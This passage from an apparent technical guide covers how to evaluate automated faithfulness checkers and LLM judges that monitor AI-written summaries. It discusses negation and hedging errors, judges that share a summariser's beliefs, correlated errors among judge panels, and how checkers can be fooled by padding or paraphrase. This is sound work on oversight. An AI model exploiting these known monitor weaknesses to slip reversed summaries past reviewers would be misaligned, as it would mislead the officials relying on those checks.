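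LLM-AggreFact now contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. GPT-4 scored 75.3% on a smaller version in 2024. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the leaderboard as of 15 November 2026, where the top five published systems are "decision models", which answer a question with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson's company develops the GauntletScore system, which puts questions to two decision models and adds a general language model unless both decision models are confident that the source supports the claim.

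| System | Average | Long news articles (AggreFact-CNN) | Meetings (TofuEval) | Expert questions (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 80.4 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 82.4 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 81.1 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 80.3 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.7 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 79.9 | 60.2 |

The averages are within a point of each other, but scores on long news articles range from 64% to 76%. These articles are probably closer to official reports than the texts in most of the other datasets. A general language model does about as well as the specialized ones. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the general model inside GauntletScore scored 79.6% alone and the whole system scored 80.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

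A balanced accuracy near 80% still leaves many errors. The two decision models inside GauntletScore each passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If one claim in ten were unsupported, about three in five of each model's flags would be false alarms. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only if both models agree on it. Compared with the general model alone, this rule avoided some false alarms but let more unsupported claims through. An official looking for rare and serious reversals would probably prefer to read every contradiction that even one model flags.

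FACTS Grounding uses language models as judges to rank models on the answers they write. Its 860 tasks ask for long answers, including summaries, based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. A filter removes answers that avoid the request, and three judges then each decide whether each remaining answer is fully grounded in the document. The original judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept the tasks and updated the judges. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report from August, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model's score may therefore change because of a change in judges.

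None of these three benchmarks reports errors in negation, hedging and attribution separately. LLM-AggreFact gives a score for each dataset, and FACTS Grounding gives one overall score. FaithBench distinguishes contradictions from unsupported additions, but not missing hedges from missing attributions. Its annotators explained most of the errors they marked, so someone could sort those errors by type. A judge that scores 79% overall might catch nearly every wrong name but overlook most missing hedges, and the score alone would not reveal this.

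A judge can also match the average human score while misgrading individual texts. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade how well a student advice assistant kept to its source documents, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average grade was 1.67, close to the human average of 1.63, but its agreement with humans on individual answers was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which studied short highlights of hotel descriptions, found that some judges marked too many errors and others too few.

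### Negated text

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested how well language models judge statements containing "not". They took statements that earlier datasets had labelled faithful or hallucinated and had GPT-4o insert one "not" into each, reversing the correct label. Their dataset, NegHalu, has 1,950 pairs. On summaries, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 51.8% and Mistral 7B's from 59.5% to 51.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

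The judges tended to flag any statement containing a negation. Across summaries, dialogues and answers to questions, Mistral flagged 578 of the 600 hallucinated statements with negations but passed only 39 of the 600 faithful ones. A judge like this would flag Summary B but would probably also flag the faithful sentence "The reviewers did not find evidence of tampering." This tendency would not help with Summary A, which contains no negation.

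NegHalu may wrongly label some sentences as faithful. Adding "not" to an invented statement often makes it true without making it faithful to the source. For example, "The agent did not delete the log at night" corrects an invented claim, but nothing in the audit-log report establishes it. A strict judge should flag that sentence, so some of the apparent bias may be correct judgement.

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, gave models a passage and asked a question about it, then the negated question. For instance, some models answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who set fire to his guitar at a 1967 festival and when asked who did not. Kim and colleagues counted how often a model answered the original question correctly and then gave the same answer to the negated one. The rate ranged from 26.1% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 43.0% for GPT-3.5 when the models answered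 in their own words, and reached 67.7% for Llama 3.1 8B in a multiple-choice version.

Larger models and models that reason at length made this mistake less often. On multiple choice, the 405B version of Llama 3.1 had a rate 37 points lower than the 8B version's. Training a small Qwen model to reason at length cut its rate from 46.9% to 17.4%. Averaged over four tasks, the rate was 40% to 47% for each of three models alone, 46.5% when they took a simple vote, and 24.5% when they debated. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still repeated its answer for 35.1% of the questions.

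The strongest model in either study was o1, from 2024, and NegHalu's models had at most eight billion parameters. Zahraei and colleagues' 2026 judge agreed almost perfectly with human labels, which is more encouraging, but the summaries were one sentence long and the prompt described silent inversion. This result doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would do on NegHalu or on the scope of a negation in a long report.

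### When the judge shares the summariser's belief

Suppose a summariser silently corrects a leaflet's claim that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. A judge that has also learned the correct advice may see a true sentence and pass it. The chance that a reversal gets through is

P(undetected reversal) = P(reversal) × P(judge misses it | reversal)

If the summariser reverses the meaning of 5% of documents and the judge misses 10% of reversals, 0.5% of the documents have an undetected reversal. If the judge instead misses 80% of these reversals because it shares a belief with the summariser, the figure is 4%. An ordinary test might still show a 10% miss rate, because it would contain few documents that contradict what the models believe.

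Studies of question answering provide direct evidence that judges rely on their own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often failed to mark answers against the supplied reference when it conflicted with what they had learned. *Task Matters* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the supplied text but was false in reality. The paper suggests that newer models such as GPT-5.2 may have the same problem, but it did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge. *Judging Against the Reference* cautions that its results may not apply to summaries.

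A judge model may be most likely to miss a reversal when the summary agrees with common knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that models ignored a negation more often when the answer was a famous person or thing. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 31 percentage points higher for the most famous quarter of the answers than for the least famous quarter.

The benchmarks provide little evidence about silent corrections, where a summary replaces a false statement in the source with a true one. Under Bao and colleagues' definition, "water is odorless" is unfaithful to a passage that says water has a smell. But an annotator could easily label a similar correction "benign" because it is true, and Tamber and colleagues removed the benign cases before calculating their 84.0% figure.

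A judge from another company helps only if it has learned something different. Every model in FaithConflict was less faithful to documents that contradicted accepted facts, so a panel of such models could all miss the same errors. *Judging Against the Reference* proposes training judges on examples in which the correct verdict contradicts what the model has learned. Another option is to hide the subject by replacing "infants", "backs" and "stomachs" with neutral labels in both texts. The judge would then have to compare the wording, though none of these studies has tested this.

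Hedging words may also sway a judge, but there is less evidence for this. The main evidence is that Belem and colleagues' certainty judge raised false alarms, and that Zahraei and colleagues' grading instructions treat "claims" in a way that could lead a judge to mark down a correctly reported allegation. This could be tested directly by giving a judge several faithful versions of a summary, with different hedges of the same strength, and checking whether the verdict changes.

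### Summaries on which careful readers disagree

Sometimes a judge and a human reader disagree because the summary has two reasonable readings. In a study by Koupaee and colleagues, linguists identified 131 (17%) of 770 sentences from meeting summaries as ambiguous, meaning faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. In 29% of these, the summary relied on an unstated inference. For example, a summary might describe a boy's parents as having "jumped in" to a pit when the source mentions only that they rescued him from it. Another 29% depended on the meaning of words, such as whether a "converted trawler" is a fishing boat.

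The largest group (34%) involved lost or blended context. In the paper's example, experts found good evidence that medical cannabis relieves chronic pain, but little or none that it helps with conditions such as depression. The summary ends with the claim that there is "limited or no convincing evidence that it works". A generous reader would take this to refer only to the other conditions. But an official deciding whether to fund cannabis for chronic pain would believe the opposite of what the experts found, so "ambiguous" seems too mild a label.

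A judge that must answer yes or no gives nearly arbitrary verdicts on ambiguous summaries. When Tamber and colleagues ran their best judge on FaithBench's 67 "questionable" summaries, it flagged 38 and passed 29. A third answer, "depends on the reading", would be more useful, but judges have trouble recognising when to give it. Koupaee and colleagues asked Llama 3 the same question 41 times and treated a split result as a sign of ambiguity, which gave a balanced accuracy of only 52.0%. Giving the model the arguments from a debate and a list of ambiguity types raised that to 71.4%.

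Disagreement between people can also mean that one of them missed an error. When FaithBench's annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, their agreement on the clear-cut cases reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75.

Koupaee and colleagues recommend removing ambiguous sentences before scoring judges, and doing so made the judges agree more closely with the human labels. When a summary is going to an overseer, it is better to rewrite the ambiguous sentence. "There is good evidence for chronic pain but not for depression" is nearly as short as the original ending and rules out the wrong reading.

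## Testing a checker with planted errors

Most published benchmark scores don't show how often a checker catches a dropped "not", "may" or "one contractor said". A user can measure this on their own documents by planting such errors in faithful summaries and counting how many the checker flags.

### The procedure

1. Collect summaries of the kind the checker will have to judge, and have people confirm against the sources that each one is faithful.
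2. Copy each summary and make one small change that alters its meaning.
3. Make a second copy with a harmless rewording in the same place.
4. Run the checker on all three versions in random order, without marking which is which.
5. Compare the scores.

Because the versions differ in only one place, any difference in score must come from that change. Let *M*(*D*, *S*) be the checker's score for a summary *S* of a source *D*, with *S*⁻ for the copy with the error and *S*⁺ for the harmless copy. A good checker meets two conditions:

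*M*(*D*, *S*) − *M*(*D*, *S*⁻) is large

*M*(*D*, *S*) − *M*(*D*, *S*⁺) is close to zero

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A checker that lowers its score after any change meets the first, and one that gives every summary 0.9 meets the second. To meet both, a checker that gives verdicts instead of scores must flag *S*⁻ and pass both *S* and *S*⁺.

### Which errors to plant

The table shows eight edits, applied to sentences from faithful summaries of the audit-log report.

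| Edit | Faithful sentence | Planted error | Harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "not" | Two sessions could not be recovered. | Two sessions could be recovered. | Two sessions were not recoverable. |
| Add "not" | Two sessions are lost. | Two sessions are not lost. | Two sessions could not be recovered. |
| Use an antonym | Seven sessions were recovered. | Seven sessions were lost. | Seven sessions were not lost. |
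| Move "no" | They found no evidence of tampering. | They found evidence of no tampering. | They did not find evidence of tampering. |
| Delete a hedge | Tampering may have gone unseen. | Tampering went unseen. | Tampering may not have been seen. |
| Add a hedge | Two sessions are lost. | Two sessions may be lost. | Two sessions could not be recovered. |
| Drop the speaker | One contractor said the gaps were deliberate. | The gaps were deliberate. | One contractor said the gaps were not accidental. |
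| Swap the speaker | One contractor said the gaps were deliberate. | The reviewers said the gaps were deliberate. | The gaps were not accidental, one contractor said. |

Every harmless rewording contains a negation. Otherwise, a checker that flags every sentence containing "not" would catch every added "not" and appear to understand negation. Mistral came close to flagging every such sentence in Seo and colleagues' tests.

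Moving "no" produces the same kind of error as the one in Summary B. The faithful sentence and the planted error contain the same words, so a checker that ignores word order can't distinguish them.

Added hedges are worth including because most entailment checkers will probably pass them, and the test shows the user how large that gap is.

### Counting the results

Suppose a user plants 200 reversals, each in a different summary, and the checker flags 160. Its measured sensitivity is 80%. Another 200 reversals would give a slightly different figure, so the user should also report a 95% confidence interval. For a measured rate *p* from *n* cases, Wilson's formula gives

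[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 74% to 85%. If the checker had caught 20 of only 25 reversals, the interval would run from 61% to 91%, too wide to show whether the checker is good or mediocre. The formula assumes the cases are independent. If the 200 reversals came from only 20 reports, the true uncertainty would probably be larger, because a checker that has trouble with one report may miss several errors in it.

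Hedges and speakers need their own rows. These are invented results for one checker:

| Planted error | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |
| Deleted hedges | 45 of 100 | 45% | 36–55% |
| Dropped speakers | 30 of 100 | 30% | 22–40% |
| All together | 235 of 400 | 59% | – |

The 59% depends on how many errors of each kind the user chose to plant, and reporting only that figure would hide that the checker misses most dropped speakers. The user also needs a separate rate for each kind of error to estimate how many distorted summaries a large collection contains.

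The harmless copies are used to measure the checker's specificity. If it flags 20 of 200, its specificity is 90%, with an interval of 85% to 93%. The user should also count how many of the original summaries the checker flagged, because if it flagged a summary before the edit, flagging the edited copy is no evidence that it detected the error.

### Early tests

In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) ran a version of this test on six checkers, including FactCC and FEQA. A program replaced verbs and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary. In one summary, for example, guests waited for a show to "end" instead of "commence". On summaries from FactCC's own test set, the six checkers caught between 13% and 46% of the antonyms. FactCC caught the fewest, although it had been the most accurate of the six (86%) on the same set before the edits. Its training examples had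 included sentences with "not" added or deleted, but no antonyms.

Chen and colleagues then retrained FactCC on half its original data plus about 35,000 examples with edits like those in the test. The retrained checker caught 80% of the antonyms. The improvement may not extend to other kinds of reversal, since FactCC's earlier training on "not" had not taught it to recognise antonyms. If a checker's developers trained it on the same edits that a user plants, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

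Their results also show why a checker should be run on the unedited summaries too. Before the edits, FactCC flagged 59% of the summaries written by people, because they were worded very differently from the articles. It flagged 63% of the sentences with an antonym, which is far higher than 13% but only slightly above the rate before the edits.

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) used a program to plant up to three errors in each of 500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Some were entity errors, which swapped names or pronouns. Others negated verbs or reversed adjectives, and the results group these as "non-entity" errors. FEQA, which scores summaries using questions about names and noun phrases, gave the unaltered summaries an average of 27.9 out of 100. At the highest error level, the average fell to 15.8 with entity errors but only to 26.1 with non-entity errors.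 The program planted somewhat fewer non-entity errors, but each entity error still lowered the score about five times as much. ROUGE-1 rose slightly as non-entity errors were added, from 10.6 to 10.9, probably because the added words, such as "did not", also appeared somewhere in the article.

For *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023), people planted one small error in each summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article, producing 889 pairs of original and altered summaries. The error type closest to reversal is the "intrinsic predicate" error, in which a verb phrase misuses material from the article. The table shows how four of the 12 scoring methods did on the main task's 116 pairs of this type. BARTScore measures how probable a language model finds the summary after reading the article.

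| Method | Pairs in which the faulty version scored lower | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 96.6% | 60.7 |
| QAFactEval | 79.3% | 66.7 |
| SummaC | 61.2% | 53.4 |
| FactCC | 49.1% | 50.1 |

BARTScore nearly always gave the faulty summary in a pair the lower score, but it was poor at separating faulty summaries from faithful ones when they came from different pairs. Faithful summaries differ in score for other reasons, such as unusual wording, and these differences can be larger than the drop caused by one error. An overseer receives a single summary, with no faithful version to compare it with. A test that reports only whether scores fell will therefore overstate how useful the checker is, so it should also report how many faulty copies score below the threshold for a flag.

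In one *BUMP* example, an annotator changed "urged" to "discouraged", and all 12 methods gave the edited summary a lower score. Only eight methods lowered the score when another annotator made an edit closer to a certainty shift, changing "has signed" to "is considering signing" in the same original summary.

### Harmless edits that move the score

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested checkers by removing errors instead of planting them. They used model-written summaries that people had found faulty and corrected with minimal changes. A good checker's score should rise after the correction. They also had a GPT-4 model reword the summaries in ways that should not change the score, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, or adding a negation without changing the meaning.

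Several of the six checkers tested responded more to the harmless edits than to the corrections. Scores from QuestEval and the learned version of SummaC did not really improve after an error was corrected. SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval (a model trained to answer yes/no questions about a text's quality) all gave much higher scores when an edit added an irrelevant sentence from the source. This often raised the score as much as a correction did, although the error was still there. A judge based on GPT-4o mini was the steadiest and consistently scored the corrected summaries higher.

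Even empty phrases could raise a score. MiniCheck gave an unsupported claim that water has "structural memory" a score of 0.005, but 0.49 after Ramprasad and Wallace appended the unfinished sentence "The document discusses". They chose this example because it was striking. On average, adding such phrases to summaries raised the affected checkers' scores by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error. A user could therefore test a fourth version with both the planted error and an irrelevant true sentence, to see whether the padding keeps the checker from catching the error.

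MiniCheck and UniEval were also very sensitive to negations that didn't change a sentence's meaning, and often gave the reworded version a lower score. In one case, "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" was reworded to say that the author "did not realize" the test "was not on the day they thought".

Mujahid and colleagues made seven kinds of harmless edit to summaries of long documents and scored them with six checkers. The table shows the average scores for summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments.

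| Checker | Original | Range after six other edits | After "equivalent" negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, larger version | 0.84 | 0.78–0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38–0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, simple version | 0.38 | 0.32–0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, learned version | 0.33 | 0.21–0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07–0.23 | 0.07 |

The negations cut the average scores of MiniCheck and UniEval by more than half. MiniCheck's average score also fell from 0.56 to 0.30 on science-fiction stories and from 0.32 to 0.19 on computer science papers.

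Many of the "equivalent" negations were not equivalent, so these drops may not be the serious failures they appear to be. GPT-4o had rewritten whole summaries, with instructions to add negations and keep the meaning. In the paper's example, the original summary says that a type of program learns from observations of fluid flow, and the rewrite says that it does not. The rewrite also changes a problem described as "unsolved" into one that "remains solved".

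Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model to compare the rewrites with the originals. It labelled 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradictions, and at most about 5% for any other edit. They argue that the high rate shows that GPT-4o did add negations, and that a negated sentence can look contradictory alone while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But "remains solved" reverses its sentence in any context. At least some of the drop in MiniCheck's score is therefore probably due to MiniCheck correctly detecting reversals, though we can't tell how much without human labels.

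Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked their rewrites, so the same doubt applies to their negation result, though less strongly. If many of the rewrites had reversed the meaning, the GPT-4o mini judge's steadiness would be a fault. However, the example they print does keep the original meaning, and the judge did respond to real corrections.

### Reversals in novels and translations

*LongNovel* (2026) tests newer judges on summaries of novels, with sources of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. The test set has 600 summaries, half of them faulty. About half of the faulty ones contain errors that language models planted on request, and the rest contain errors that models made without being asked. One of the eight error types, "logical inversion", is a polarity reversal.

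Longer sources made the task harder for some models but not for others. Between the shortest and longest sources, balanced accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 78.5% to 74.0% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 78.5% to 83.0% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Only 100 summaries came from the longest sources, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The benchmark also measures sensitivity by error type, and counts an error as caught only if the judge's explanation identifies it. This rule makes sense for any planted-error test, since a judge may flag a summary for an imaginary fault and miss the real one. Wrong numbers and events were the easiest errors to catch, followed by logical inversions, and then by errors in time order and cause. GPT-5.2 caught 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in time order.

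*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) planted errors in translations, so its results are only indirect evidence about summaries. Many programs score a machine translation by comparing it with a human one. *REBEAL* kept the machine translation fixed and altered the human one, for example by changing "The drug improved symptoms" to "The drug did not improve symptoms". If the score rose when the human translation became wrong, that counted as a violation.

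Across the five programs that use a human translation, the violation rate was only 2% to 7% for reversed statements, compared with 23% to 98% for swapped names. The programs therefore nearly always lowered their scores for a reversal, but often only slightly. Typing errors lowered the scores two to nine times as much. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the typing errors affected 30% to 90% of the text, while a reversal may add only one word. But it shows how a text with a reversed statement could still score too high to be flagged, as with BARTScore in *BUMP*.

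None of the studies in this section gives a separate result for deleted hedges or dropped speakers. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing a speaker swap, with one edit that changed who had posted a tweet, but their results combine it with every other change of name or place. Earlier sections described tests of Kwon's word lists and Belem and colleagues' certainty judge on hedges, but a user of any other checker will probably have to measure how often it catches these errors.

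### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Results from planted errors don't always carry over to the mistakes models make. Gabriel and colleagues found that FEQA's average score fell steadily as they planted more errors in the BBC summaries. But on 250 summaries written by a model, FEQA's scores barely correlated with the number of errors people found (0.04, when a good checker's correlation would be clearly negative). Methods that responded wrongly to planted errors, such as ROUGE-1, generally responded wrongly to real ones too. A planted-error test may therefore be more useful for ruling out bad checkers than for confirming good ones.

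Planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than errors that models make, so the sensitivity measured with them could be too high or too low. Ma and colleagues found that most methods had an ROC AUC of 50 to 70 on their human-written errors, compared with 70 to 84 on errors that models had made in summaries of similar articles.

Adding "not" to a random sentence usually makes it less plausible, as when a summary says that infants should not sleep on their backs. But the silent inversions that Zahraei and colleagues found make a summary more plausible, because the model replaces a surprising claim with a familiar one. A judge that relies on its own knowledge would easily catch the random negations but miss the silent inversions, so a test that used only random negations would overestimate how well the judge detects reversals.

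Ramprasad and Wallace found some evidence that a judge can favor a true statement over one the source supports. They gave their GPT judge encyclopedia articles in which a fact had been replaced with a falsehood, along with two summaries, one that matched the altered article and one that gave the true fact. The judge scored the true but unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases. The 3% rate is low, but each of these summaries contained a simple factual claim. A set of planted errors should include summaries that "correct" surprising claims in their sources.

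A user can also start from real errors and have people correct them, as in the summaries that Ramprasad and Wallace used. This gives natural errors, each paired with a corrected version, but finding enough reversals may be slow. At an error rate like that in Asgari and colleagues' clinical notes, a reader would have to check about 1,600 notes to find 200 false negations. A practical compromise is to collect a few dozen real errors from the summariser in use, copy their patterns when planting the rest, and report results for the two groups separately.

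Planted errors are a less reliable test for a checker that was trained on them. *LongNovel* reports that training a small Qwen model on natural errors alone raised its balanced accuracy on the shortest sources only from 56.8% to 57.7%, while adding planted errors raised it to 77.3%. But about half the faulty test summaries at that length contained errors planted in the same way, so part of the gain may come from recognising how the planting models write.

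### Checking the planted set

A planted "error" that leaves the meaning intact makes a checker look worse than it is. Suppose 20 of the 200 reversals in the worked example left the meaning intact, and the checker correctly passed all 20. It then caught 160 of the 180 real errors, or 89% rather than 80%. A copy meant to be harmless that accidentally reverses the meaning lowers the measured specificity in the same way.

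Such mistakes are common enough to matter. When Chen and colleagues checked 50 altered sentences for each kind of edit, just over 90% had the correct label and about 85% were grammatical. Ma and colleagues found that 16% of their annotators' edits were not the kind requested, and had to relabel them. Some annotators had changed a quantity when asked to change a time or place.

The remedy is to have a second person read each source with its three versions, in random order, and say which are faithful. If that person's answers for a set differ from the intended labels, the user should drop the set or have both people discuss it. The teams behind the two 2026 tests used similar checks. Two annotators for *LongNovel* compared faulty summaries with faithful ones side by side and reached an agreement of 0.90. Kim and colleagues showed native speakers 300 pairs of translations in each language, and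 the speakers preferred the unaltered version in 99.8% of cases. Preferring one text is easier than confirming that the other is wrong in the intended way, so asking a second person which versions are faithful is more informative.

A second check looks for clues unrelated to meaning. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small program to predict faithfulness from surface features, such as how many words a summary shares with its source and how much shorter it is. All six of their checkers did worse on the summaries that this program got wrong. A user can train a similar program on part of the planted set and test how well it predicts which of the remaining copies contain errors. If it does much better than chance, the faulty copies probably share some surface feature. For example, they may be shorter because the edits deleted hedges and speakers, and a checker could then score well by detecting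 length alone. To remove that clue, the user can plant some errors that add words and some that remove them, and include harmless copies of matching length.

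## Running checks over a large collection

Even a checker that does well on a planted-error test can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an agency holds 100,000 summaries, of which 500 (0.5%) reverse their source's meaning and the rest are faithful. It runs a checker with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity over all of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
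| Inverted | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Faithful | 2,985 | 96,515 | 99,500 |
| Total | 3,385 | 96,615 | 100,000 |

Only 400 of the 3,385 flags, or 12%, are correct. For a base rate *r*, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the share of correct flags is

*r* × Se ÷ [*r* × Se + (1 − *r*) × (1 − Sp)]

Better sensitivity would barely make the flags more reliable. If the checker caught all 500 inversions with the same specificity, only 14% of its flags would be correct, while raising specificity to 99% instead would bring that share to 29%. The flags are still useful, because someone who reads all 3,385 flagged summaries finds 400 inversions, compared with about 17 in the same number of summaries picked at random.

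### Adding a second check

Suppose the checker is an entailment model, and a language-model judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity re-examines everything it flags. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the judge keeps 360 of the 400 real inversions and only 149 of the 2,985 false alarms, so about 71% of the remaining flags are correct. The judge also wrongly rejects 40 real inversions, which raises the total missed to 140.

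The two models' mistakes may not be independent. With a specificity of 95%, the judge would wrongly flag 4,975 faithful summaries if it were run on the whole collection. These could include all 2,985 of the entailment model's false alarms, for instance if both models have trouble with heavily reworded sentences, and the judge would then remove none of them.

| False alarms the judge repeats | Real inversions left | False alarms left | Correct flags |
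|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent mistakes) | 360 | 149 | 71% |
| Half | 360 | 1,493 | 19% |
| All | 360 | 2,985 | 11% |

Shared misses matter more if the agency runs both models on every summary and flags any that fails either check. If the models' mistakes are independent, the pair would catch 490 of the 500 inversions and raise about 7,800 false alarms. If the judge's 50 misses are all among the entailment model's 100, the pair would catch only 450.

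Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of language-model judges was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. By the standard formula, *n* judges whose errors all correlate at ρ are worth *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent votes. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are therefore worth 2.2 votes, and the agency cannot raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.6, by adding more judges with the same correlation.

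According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Two top judges from one company may therefore be a poor pair, even if neither shares the summariser's beliefs.

An agency can measure the overlap by running both models on 2,000 summaries that people have confirmed as faithful. At the rates above, the entailment model should flag about 60 and the judge about 100. If their mistakes are independent, both models will flag about three of the same summaries. If they both flag 40, the judge will remove only a third of the entailment model's false alarms.

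### Similar accuracy, different flags

Checkers of different kinds may share fewer mistakes. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-examined five checkers on the validation data of LLM-AggreFact, divided into 14 datasets. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo and the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, had nearly the same average balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%). Yet on five of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one flagged.

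That is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine two checkers, but using only one is risky because the choice of checker determines which summaries people reread. Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On questions written by experts, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse.

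Godbole and Jia also found that the checkers shared a weakness. In the summarisation datasets, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most word pairs with the source. They also tended to flag supported claims that were worded very differently from the source. Summary A is copied text with a single word dropped, so two checkers that disagree about many other summaries could both miss its error.

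The checkers' mistakes also distorted the error rates measured for each summariser. On TofuEval's summaries of interviews, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%. Three of them reported too few errors for every summariser, and the other two reported too many. At worst, GPT-4 Turbo's error rate was 12.9 percentage points too low for single claims and 29.8 points too low for whole summaries. The gap is larger for whole summaries because a summary counts as faulty if any claim in it is faulty, so missing one faulty claim can make the whole summary look faithful.

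Comparisons between summarisers were somewhat more reliable. In 26% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged whether the two systems differed significantly, and MiniCheck did so in 20%. But no checker ranked a system as significantly better when the human labels showed it was significantly worse.

### Choosing the first check

Summaries that pass the first check get no further checks, so the first check needs high sensitivity. It also has to use little compute, since it runs on every summary.

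The similarity between the embeddings of a source and its summary is fast to calculate but depends heavily on wording. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, paired each of 8,327 short texts with a near-copy containing one wrong fact and a faithful rewrite in a different style. For example, the near-copy of a physics abstract changed a magnesium surface to a beryllium one. The embedding model gave the near-copy a higher similarity score than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases, with averages of 0.99 and 0.83 respectively.

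The test is harsh, because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. But a filter that passes the most similar summaries would make the same mistake, passing a reversal that drops only a "not" and sending faithful paraphrases for checking. Adeola trained the model on such examples, which helped, but it still scored the wrong near-copy higher about 71% of the time. On ordinary summaries, the correlation between its scores and experts' consistency ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.02, probably because the training had made it penalise omissions.

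Question-answering checkers are a poor first check because they run several models on every summary. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) left them out of *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* partly for this reason. They chose training examples using one similarity score and one entailment score, and kept only the pairs of summaries that both scores ranked in the same order. An overseer might instead read the cases on which two checkers disagree, since at least one checker must be wrong.

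It makes more sense to run a small entailment model first. If each of the 100,000 summaries has five sentences, checking them all at the 2024 prices in *MiniCheck* would cost about $9 with that paper's small model and $4,100 with GPT-4. Running GPT-4 only on the 3,385 flagged summaries would cost about $140.

Human reading costs far more. If comparing a summary with its source takes ten minutes, at $60 an hour, reading all 3,385 flagged summaries would cost $33,850. Reading only the 509 that remain after an independent judge checks them would cost $5,090. Even at ten cents a summary, the judge would add only $339.

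A system can also switch to a stronger model when a weaker one has low confidence, instead of relying on flags. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a cascade of judge models with a statistical guarantee that limits how often the accepted verdicts disagree with human judgments. This reduces computation, but a judge that has the same bias as the summariser may be confident in a wrong verdict. The guarantee limits only the average rate of disagreement, so it allows some of these errors.

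### Setting the threshold

Most checkers produce a score, and the user decides how bad a score must be before the program flags a summary. These invented figures show how one checker might behave at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real inversions flagged | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 85% | 475 | 14,925 | 3% |
| Middle | 80% | 97% | 400 | 2,985 | 12% |
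| Strict | 50% | 99.8% | 250 | 199 | 56% |

The loose threshold is impractical if people read every flag. It is much more practical if an independent judge reads the flags first, because the judge would pass 428 real inversions and 746 false alarms on to people. With the same judge, people would find 68 more inversions than at the middle threshold, but would also read about 600 more false alarms. At ten minutes each, that is roughly an hour and a half of reading for each extra inversion, which seems worthwhile if a missed inversion could lead someone to clear a dangerous system.

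A threshold that maximises balanced accuracy is a poor choice for rare errors, because balanced accuracy gives a one-point loss of specificity (995 more false alarms here) the same weight as a one-point loss of sensitivity (five more missed inversions). Godbole and Jia's experiments on correcting error rates showed that such a threshold doesn't help in estimating how common errors are either.

### Estimating the true rate

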